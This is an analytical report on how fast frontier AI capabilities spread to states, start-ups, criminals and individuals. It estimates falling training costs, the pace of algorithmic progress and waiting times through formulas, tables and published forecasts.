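# How Soon Frontier AI Capabilities Will Become Widely Accessible

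## What it means for a frontier capability to spread

Frontier AI capability is what the best AI models can do at a given time. It appears first at a few companies that can pay for enormous amounts of computing power, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of it later reaches smaller firms, governments, criminals and private individuals. Forecasts of how long that takes differ by years.

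Much of the disagreement over when frontier AI will become widely accessible comes from what people mean by "access", and from whether the "frontier" in their forecast is a fixed level of capability or moves as models improve. Some people expect broad access to remain five to ten years away, because training a frontier model costs more than almost anyone can spend. Others expect it much sooner, pointing to how little it now costs to train or run a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reported in October that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. That finding is about the price of using a model, which a person can do without being able to build one or even have a copy of it.

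### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), often hundreds of billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Training starts with random weights and searches for better ones. The model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer usually trains the model further on narrower material, such as worked problems. The result is a file of weights, and running the model from that file is called inference.

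Developers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. "Compute" loosely means both this work and the chips that do it; training compute is the total FLOP used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token and inference about two. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from the same model needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about thirty billion such answers.

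Capability can spread because using a model costs much less than creating one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many more actors can afford to misuse such a model than to make one. The gap between the two costs has since narrowed. Developers now get part of their gains by letting a model do more computing before it answers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Someone who has the weights but can afford only short answers does not get the model's full performance.

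### Four things that "access" can mean

The weakest form of spread is hosted access, in which people use a model through servers run by its developer or a cloud company, and the weights never leave those servers. Such access is already broad. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, though use is very uneven, at over half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Price is not much of an obstacle in rich countries. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so submitting a short novel of 100,000 tokens and getting 20,000 tokens back costs $1.60. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reprints a post in which Noam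 Brown of OpenAI put the entry price for subscribers at $20 a month.

But a subscriber's access to the frontier depends on other people's permission. Hosts can and do monitor users and limit or end their access, and governments can step in too. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two grades, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, goes to every paying subscriber, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials were to approve access "customer by customer", according to press reports collected in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The delay was short, and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

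Someone who runs their own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's permission to use it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies. In one week of November 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers while the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Running a copy still requires chips, and the largest models need more than a home computer.

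Training an equivalent model is the most demanding kind of access, since it takes compute, data and skilled people, but it is also the only kind that does not depend on somebody else's release, leak or carelessness. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. One of their examples is Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT on which Stanford University researchers spent less than $600. The researchers took LLaMA, a model that Meta had already trained, and trained it a little further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, a method called distillation. The price can easily mislead because it covers only this last step and leaves out what Meta and OpenAI had spent on the models Alpaca relied on.

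"Proliferation" is best reserved for running a copy of a model or training an equivalent, because in both cases an actor has the capability without the original developer's permission. By this definition, even a large rise in ChatGPT subscriptions is not proliferation.

Effective use, the last of these, does not follow from any of the others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two most capable, met the institute's standard for an employee. A weaker model can be good enough for other tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an experiment on the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used published fixes to find the flaws behind them and built working attacks on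 six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human input. It failed against Chrome. The experiment ran in an offline sandbox, and the $1,000, though a small sum, does not include the expertise of the researchers who set it up, which a criminal would have to supply or hire.

### Who wants access, and what they can spend

Budgets differ so much that "widely accessible" means little unless we specify to whom. The sums below are order-of-magnitude estimates for comparison, not survey results, and the budgets of actors of the same kind can easily differ a hundredfold.

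| Actor | Rough yearly budget for computing | Most demanding access within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI or cloud company | $10 billion to over $100 billion | Training a model that moves the frontier |
| State | $100 million to tens of billions | Running any open-weight model; for a few states, training close to the frontier |
| Start-up | $1 million to $1 billion | Adapting open-weight models, or training models below the frontier |
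| Criminal group | $10,000 to $10 million | Running a copy on rented or stolen computing |
| Individual | $100 to $10,000 | Hosted use, or a small open-weight model at home |

A state with enough money may still lack the chips. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The contrast between training a model and using a downloaded one is greatest for a criminal group, which could not have afforded the tens of millions of dollars that a training run cost in 2023 but can easily afford a $1,000 attack with a downloaded model. So a forecast can correctly predict who will be able to train a model and still be wrong about what criminals will be able to do with one.

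### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The other ambiguity concerns the level of capability. A fixed capability is a constant level of performance, such as that of GPT-4 at its release, while the frontier moves whenever somebody builds a better model. Comparing the two requires a common scale. The most useful is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single number.

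The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its basic form the expected score of a model with capability C on a test with difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a stands for how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get half marks. The units are arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. Only differences carry meaning. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete.

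On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The scores shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index. A later edition puts GPT-4 at 126.2, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put Astra at 166. In November Epoch changed its statistical method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the index now expresses uncertainty better. Astra now scores 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, has the record at 174. The frontier has risen about 48 points in under four years, and since September 2024 it has risen about 14 points a year.

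No company leads this frontier for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that from February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times and leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. This shows fierce competition among a few very rich developers, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

For everybody else, GPT-4's level is the better thing to watch. In Epoch AI's table for the summer of 2026, the earliest open-weight model to score above GPT-4 is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0, in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 appeared. The two models' margins of error overlap, so the date is not certain. The first clear lead in the table belongs to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, whose margin of error does not overlap with GPT-4's. By August 2025, anyone could download a model better than the 2023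 frontier, but not one that matched the current frontier. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b, which has about a twentieth as many weights as Meta's model, scored 136.8, about ten points above GPT-4 and thirteen below GPT-5, which came out the same week.

All such comparisons may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the tests, which would inflate their scores on the index.

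Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, explain that better chips and training methods make each dollar of computing go further, which has two effects at once. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which the largest spenders use to get further ahead.

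Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and the best model a start-up can train is always 20 points below it. The start-up then reaches each level about seventeen months after the leaders (20 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.4 years), but it never reaches the current frontier. In this case, it is true both that every capability spreads within a year and a half and that small developers never catch up.

The lines need not stay parallel. Heim and Pilz assume that all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains and keep their spending constant. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than the rest and may keep their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap. If a leader publishes its weights, the gap closes immediately. Once a model does a task as well as it can be done, a lead on the index gives no further advantage on that task, and only the fixed level matters.

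The two positions can both be true if the long forecast is about the frontier as it advances and the short one is about a fixed level of capability. The long forecast is already wrong if it means that open-weight models trail the frontier by at least five years. The best open-weight model in November 2026 would then be no better than the best model of November 2021, well before GPT-4, and Llama 3.1-405B is already better than that. Five to ten years is still a possible estimate of when many actors could pay to train a frontier model themselves, or of how long the newest capabilities would stay scarce if developers stopped publishing weights. The short forecast assumes that Fable 5.2's level will spread as quickly as GPT-4's did in 2024 and 2025, which is not guaranteed.

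## How the cost of training to a fixed capability falls

The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 is the number of FLOP required times the price per FLOP. Since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, better methods have reduced the number of FLOP required, and better chips have reduced the price of each. Because these gains multiply, moderate yearly progress in both makes the cost of a fixed capability fall steeply.

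Let C₀ be the cost of the first training run to reach some level of capability, h the yearly gain in computing per dollar, and a the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The cost of matching that run t years later is

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ, where r = h × a

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) takes both rates from Epoch AI's research. Computing power per dollar on AI chips was doubling every 2.1 years, so h = 2^(1/2.1) ≈ 1.39. The compute a language model needed to reach a given performance was halving every 8.4 months, so a = 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.69. Multiplying the two gives r ≈ 3.7.

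Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. If the cost falls by a factor of r ≈ 3.7 each year, matching GPT-4 would cost about $27 million after one year, $7 million after two and $500,000 after four, in 2026. Altman gave no breakdown, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published Scharre's report, notes that his figure may include earlier experiments. Scharre instead started from Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million for the final training run alone, and calculated a cost of $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

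Doubling the starting cost C₀ delays every later price by only about six months, but an error in r compounds every year. Epoch AI's 95% intervals ran from 5.3 to 13 months for algorithms and from 1.6 to 2.9 years for hardware. At the slow end of both, r is 2.4, and matching a $100 million run from 2022 costs $3 million in 2026. At the fast end of both, r is 7.4 and the cost is about $33,000.

In March 2024, Scharre projected that the cost of training to any given level of capability would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years, or about 4x a year, though his exact rates give about 740-fold. He described this as a projection of existing trends rather than a prediction, and it assumes that algorithmic improvements stay widely available.

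Most of the projected fall in cost comes from better algorithms. At Scharre's rates, computing becomes about 5 times cheaper over five years, while the amount needed to reach a given capability shrinks by a factor of about 140. He priced a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $155 million in 2024. Better hardware alone would reduce the cost of a run that size to $30 million after five years. With better algorithms as well, training a model with the same capability would cost less than $1 million after four years.

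### How fast algorithms improve

Anyone can look up a chip's price and speed. Improvement in algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in size, data and date at once. Their central estimates of this improvement range from about 3x to about 60x a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors, is the source of the 3x figure behind Scharre's 8.4 months. The paper uses data on 230 language models to fit a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of weights, the amount of text it trained on and its date. It found that training efficiency rose about 20,000-fold over nine years, or 3x a year. About a fifth of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now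 use. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the narrower training that follows.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6x by another route. They used the statistical scale that underlies the ECI and assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability additional compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which Meta had trained with the same recipe. Twelve Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had risen by 0.297 a year. With capability held constant, the compute required therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

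The result depends heavily on k. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. With statistical error included, the range is from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result was so different, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

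The highest figures, 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Scher's method is the most direct of the three. He chose a score on Artificial Analysis's index, listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through their compute over time. He repeated this for scores from 5 to 60. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was 57x.

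Trend lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports estimates from 2x to 30,000x for individual scores. The first model to reach one of these scores was Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. A critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for using a lot of compute. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x, and the critic conceded the point. Scher's best guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

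These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. The 3x figure covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues got 6x after excluding distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final run. Scher kept distilled models because he was measuring catch-up, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper for anyone to reach an old capability level by any means. He also scored each reasoning model at its highest effort, so some of the apparent fall in training cost comes from using more compute when the model is run. Later models may also have been tuned more towards the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

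Catch-up is the right thing to measure for the spread of a fixed capability, because a start-up that wants to match GPT-4 can use everything others have published since, including text written by better models. But a catch-up rate cannot simply be applied in the formula over many years, as the table shows. The table applies each central estimate, along with 1.39x a year from hardware, to a $100 million training run from 2022.

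| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Combined yearly fall in cost (r) | Cost of matching the run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2x | $330,000 |
| 6x | 8.3x | $21,000 |
| 16x | 22x | $400 |
| 60x | 83x | $2 |

Two dollars rents one AI chip for about an hour, which isn't enough to train a model as good as GPT-4. Scher doesn't claim it is. His data cover two and a half years, and his forecast extends only one more. Rates like these can hold only for a short time, soon after an expensive model has reached a capability level and cheaper models are following. For a score of 20, just below GPT-4's 21.5, his data show the cost falling more slowly, by 8.6x a year between March 2023 and July 2025.

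Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated progress at about 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and acknowledged that one of his models had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see unpublished methods, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Both estimates imply substantial yearly progress, but at either rate, matching GPT-4 in 2026 would still cost at least thousands of dollars.

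### What matching an earlier model has actually cost

Actual prices are a better guide, though few developers publish them. Image classification has the longest record. Heim and Pilz cite a fall of at least 200-fold in the cost of ImageNet training over four years, or about 3.8x a year from hardware and algorithms together. Scharre later used almost exactly the same rate for language models.

Studies that measured only compute found slower progress in the earlier years. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. A later study that ran to 2022 put the rate at about 2.5x a year. The choice of target affects these results. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithmic progress look small. They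 might need an impossible amount to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

The earliest example for language models is GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training it cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Mosaic sold training services, so it had an interest in reporting a low figure.

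DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, allows a similar check at GPT-4's level. Its training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 and performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1-405B scores slightly above GPT-4 on the ECI. GPT-4's final run cost $50 million two years earlier, so DeepSeek's cost implies a fall of about 3x a year. Scharre had projected $4 million for 2024.

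The comparison with Meta is a poor basis for estimating how fast training costs fall. An elevenfold saving in the five months between the two releases would amount to over 300x a year. Meta had used a simple design and a great deal of compute, whereas DeepSeek had few chips and a strong reason to economise. Some observers also doubt DeepSeek's figures.

A cheaper example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, which also outscores GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. This much compute would cost $750,000 at GPT-4's price per operation, or about $280,000 after adjusting for three years of falling hardware prices. The actual cost could easily have been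 twice that, because developers rarely get the same amount of useful work out of every chip.

| Target | First cost | Later cost | Implied yearly fall (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on ImageNet | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | at least 3.8x |
| GPT-3 | at least $4.6 million (2020) | about a tenth, as claimed by Mosaic (2022) | about 3.2x |
| GPT-4, matched by DeepSeek-V3 | $50 million (2022) | $5.6 million (2024) | about 3x |
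| GPT-4, matched by gpt-oss-20b | $50 million (2022) | about $280,000 (2025) | about 5.6x |

The two GPT-4 rows probably understate the fall, because both later models are better than GPT-4 and neither developer was looking for the cheapest way to match it. At GPT-4's level, the record suggests a rate of 4x to 8x a year for hardware and algorithms together. Scharre's figure is at the bottom of that range, and his projection has held up well so far. Since computing has not become more expensive per operation, a developer with OpenAI's methods should be able to train a GPT-4-level model in late 2026 for a few hundred thousand dollars or less.

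### What the price of a run leaves out

However, few developers have OpenAI's methods. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b but not its training data, so an outsider with $280,000 could not simply repeat the run.

The price of a final run also leaves out earlier failed runs and experiments. For GPT-4, these may explain the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million and Altman's figure of $100 million. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours likewise cover only the final run. Later developers have an advantage in this preliminary work because the leader has already shown that the target can be reached and has often revealed something about how to reach it.

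Staff are a larger expense for small developers. Pilz and colleagues warn that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem and that money for computing does not guarantee a good model. A start-up that needed twenty engineers at $300,000 a year each would pay them $6 million a year, about twenty times the price of the run. If the price of the run then fell to a quarter, the total cost of the project would fall by less than 4%. Cheaper computing therefore no longer makes much difference to who can train a GPT-4-level model from scratch, although it still matters a great deal at the frontier.

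The largest hidden cost may be data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress at 10x a year would make the later model's methods nearly a million times more efficient. Ho doubts this because the two designs have so much in common, and suspects that better training data explains much of the difference. Developers now filter their text heavily, have other models write some of it, and buy specialist material. Surge AI, which sells such data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. To the extent that better data makes training more efficient, part of the cost has moved from computing to data. A newcomer would have to pay for the data again or get it from another developer's model by distillation.

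Another question is whether small developers can use the same algorithmic improvements as large ones. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, from compute-dependent advances, which do little or even cause harm at small scale and become useful only in larger runs. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the compute that the old method needs divided by the compute that the new one needs for the same performance.

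The transformer is their main example of a compute-dependent advance. In the original 2017 experiments, a basic transformer matched the best earlier model for translating English into French with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of over 20x. Another example is the mixture-of-experts design, used in DeepSeek-V3, which divides a model into many parts and activates only a few of them for each token. Its gain is about 7x and is greatest in runs above 10²³ FLOP.

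Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 to test the distinction. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of 3.5x. The compute-dependent techniques made the smallest models worse and matched the older methods as the models grew. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, contrasts the 3.5x with gains of 10x to 50x or more from compute-dependent advances in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Those larger figures come from earlier publications. The team's biggest model had only 165 million weights, far too few to show such gains directly.

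*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides better evidence that scale matters. Its researchers trained transformers alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating these results to 10²³ FLOP implies a total efficiency gain of over 20,000-fold from the older methods to the modern transformer. Most of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. However, the largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result assumes that the pattern continues across another five orders of magnitude.

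If they are right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. This matters for the formula because a developer who trains to a fixed capability uses less compute every year, and eventually the run becomes too small for compute-dependent methods to help, so the yearly gain shrinks. GPT-4-level training may be getting close to that point, since gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the mixture-of-experts design works best above 10²³. The transformer is less of a constraint because it already helped in runs tens of thousands of times smaller. Assuming a constant r is therefore safer for the first few years after a capability appears than for the tenth.

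Large developers also have an advantage in discovering compute-dependent methods, because some valuable ideas look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can get. But smaller developers can copy a method even if only a large company could have discovered it. Google published the transformer and DeepSeek published its designs, and developers everywhere now use both. Secrecy is a bigger threat to Scharre's projection. He noted in 2024 that leading laboratories had begun to withhold details of their best models, and that costs would fall more slowly for everybody else if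 this continued.

Even so, one developer can bear all these costs for everyone else. Scharre observes that as the cost falls, someone who can afford the training run is more likely to be willing to give the model away. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, cost $600,000 to train, and its developers released it for anyone to download.

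## How a forecast of five to ten years is reached

Projections of training cost imply a delay of five to ten years for an actor with a modest budget that has to train its own model. The few published estimates in that range are narrower and cover particular capabilities and actors. All of them depend on the cost of the first training run, how fast that cost falls, and how much the actor can spend.

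### The waiting time

If the first run to reach a capability cost C₀, matching it t years later costs C₀ / rᵗ. An actor with a budget of B can afford the run once its cost has fallen to B, so the waiting time is

T = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula puts a date on what Heim and Pilz call the access effect. Suppose a run cost $100 million and the cost falls 4x a year. A start-up with $1 million needs a hundredfold fall and waits ln(100) / ln(4) = 3.3 years. A group with $100,000 waits 5.0 years.

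Only the ratio of C₀ to B matters, so each row of the table covers every pair of sums with the same ratio. Experience with GPT-4 supports rates of 4x to 8x a year, and 2.5x is near the slow end of the estimates Scharre used.

| First cost and later budget | Fall needed | Years at 2.5x | Years at 4x | Years at 6x | Years at 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $10 million | 10x | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
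| $100 million to $1 million | 100x | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| $100 million to $100,000, or $1 billion to $1 million | 1,000x | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| $1 billion to $100,000, or $10 billion to $1 million | 10,000x | 10.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| $10 billion to $100,000 | 100,000x | 12.6 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

If costs fall 4x a year, they fall about a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten. A capability that first cost $1 billion would then cost about $1 million after five years and $1,000 after ten. A forecast of ten years therefore makes sense only for access by private individuals, or if costs fall more slowly than they have so far.

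Of the numbers a forecaster has to estimate, r, the factor by which the cost falls each year, matters most. If r is 4, a $1 billion run takes 6.6 years to come down to $100,000. An error of a factor of ten in the starting cost or the budget changes that wait by 1.7 years. If r is 2.5 instead of 4, the wait grows by 3.4 years, and if r is 8, it shrinks by 2.2 years. Overestimating r is a more serious mistake than underestimating it by the same factor, since halving r from 4 to 2 doubles the wait, while doubling it to 8 cuts the wait by only a third.

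The choice of actor can matter even more. If the cost falls by a factor of four each year, the same $1 billion capability is 1.7 years away for a company with $100 million and 8.3 years away for a criminal group with $10,000.

The waits also get longer as the frontier gets more expensive. Scharre estimated in 2024 that the cost of frontier training runs was doubling every ten months, or growing about 2.3x a year. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of four each year, each year's new capabilities take about 0.6 years longer to become affordable on a given budget than those of the year before. A forecast based on GPT-4's history would therefore underestimate how long a small developer must wait to train something like today's best models.

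The longer waits in the table are doubtful, because r may not stay constant for that long. The table also leaves out engineers' pay, which a group with $100,000 may never be able to afford, however cheap computing gets.

### Published estimates near five years

Scharre's estimate is near the lower end of the range. He projected that frontier models would use about 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s, and that algorithmic progress would then take approximately five years to let anyone who can afford 10²⁶ FLOP train a model as capable as the 2028 frontier. At his halving time of 8.4 months, this hundredfold reduction in compute would take 4.7 years. On his hardware trend, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $8 million by 2033, which many start-ups but few criminal groups could afford.

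The same study gives a much shorter estimate, two to three years, for actors that export controls prevent from getting better chips. This estimate assumes an actor as rich as the leading laboratories. Scharre projected that a frontier run costing $10 billion in 2028 would cost $120 billion on old chips. At his rate of algorithmic progress, that cost falls to $10 billion in 2.5 years. Some of his later cost figures are lower than his own assumptions imply. He projects that the $120 billion cost will fall to $600 million by 2032, but halving it every 8.4 months for four years gives about $2.3 billion.

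A figure of five years also appears in a simulation that MIT Sloan describes. One model's computing budget grows about 3.6x a year, while a "meek" model has a budget of $1,000. The better-funded model's lead in performance grows for roughly five years and then shrinks, so the meek model takes longer than that to catch up.

Some much shorter forecasts predict when a capability will first exist, rather than when it will become widely accessible. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the warning was that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. This is compatible with any view of how long such AI will then remain expensive.

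### An AI scientist for a few million dollars

The most detailed published case for a delay of five to ten years is *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap*, an essay that Felix Choussat posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. He considers the ability to give expert scientific advice in every discipline, including the biology that a terrorist would need to make a pathogen. He chose this capability because past groups that wanted biological weapons often had money but lacked expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, spent millions of dollars on producing anthrax but used a harmless vaccine strain.

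Choussat takes 10³⁵ FLOP as the compute needed to train such a model with 2023 methods, about five billion times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. This is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, so a developer with better algorithms needs fewer actual operations. No developer could carry out 10³⁵ actual operations with present equipment. The steps of a large training run must happen in sequence, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the resulting delays could cap runs on modern chips at as little as 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

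Choussat then estimates how quickly effective compute gets cheaper. He starts with algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, lowers that rate because progress in one area of AI does not fully carry over to others, and adds the improvement in chips. He concludes that the effective compute a dollar buys will roughly triple each year until progress slows around 2040. He therefore expects a frontier laboratory to be able to afford the AI scientist by the early 2030s. He imagines a start-up raising $110 million to train an AI biologist in 2035, and expects the cost to fall to single-digit millions by the end of the 2030s.

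A developer with a few million dollars could have an AI scientist roughly five to nine years after the first laboratory does. The wait is about fourteen years when counted from 2025, when the essay was written, because the AI scientist has to exist before it can get cheaper.

### Where 10³⁵ FLOP comes from

The estimate goes back to *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), which looked for an upper bound on the compute needed to match human experts. The paper assumes that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. The better the model, the more of its text the judge has to read before noticing a difference, so a required level of skill can be expressed as a length of text.

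Choussat explains the idea with a biased coin. It takes about 650 flips to be 90% sure that a coin is unfair if it lands heads 55% of the time, and over 16,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time. A model that differs only slightly from a human writer is similarly hard to detect.

The link to compute is a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a language model's average error per token:

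L = E + P / N^α + Q / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and P, Q, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The excess, L − E, also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a model wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes a total of ln(9) ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. Human judges miss many clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need s times as much text as an ideal judge. The number of tokens that a human judge has to read is then roughly

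k ≈ 2.2 × s / (L − E)

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the method into a forecast, uses a median of 53 for s. Its range for k has a midpoint of about 21,000 tokens, several times the length of an average scientific paper. With these values, a model's excess error can be at most about 0.0055 per token. According to the scaling law, the minimum compute needed to train a model to this standard is between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the figure in Choussat's essay.

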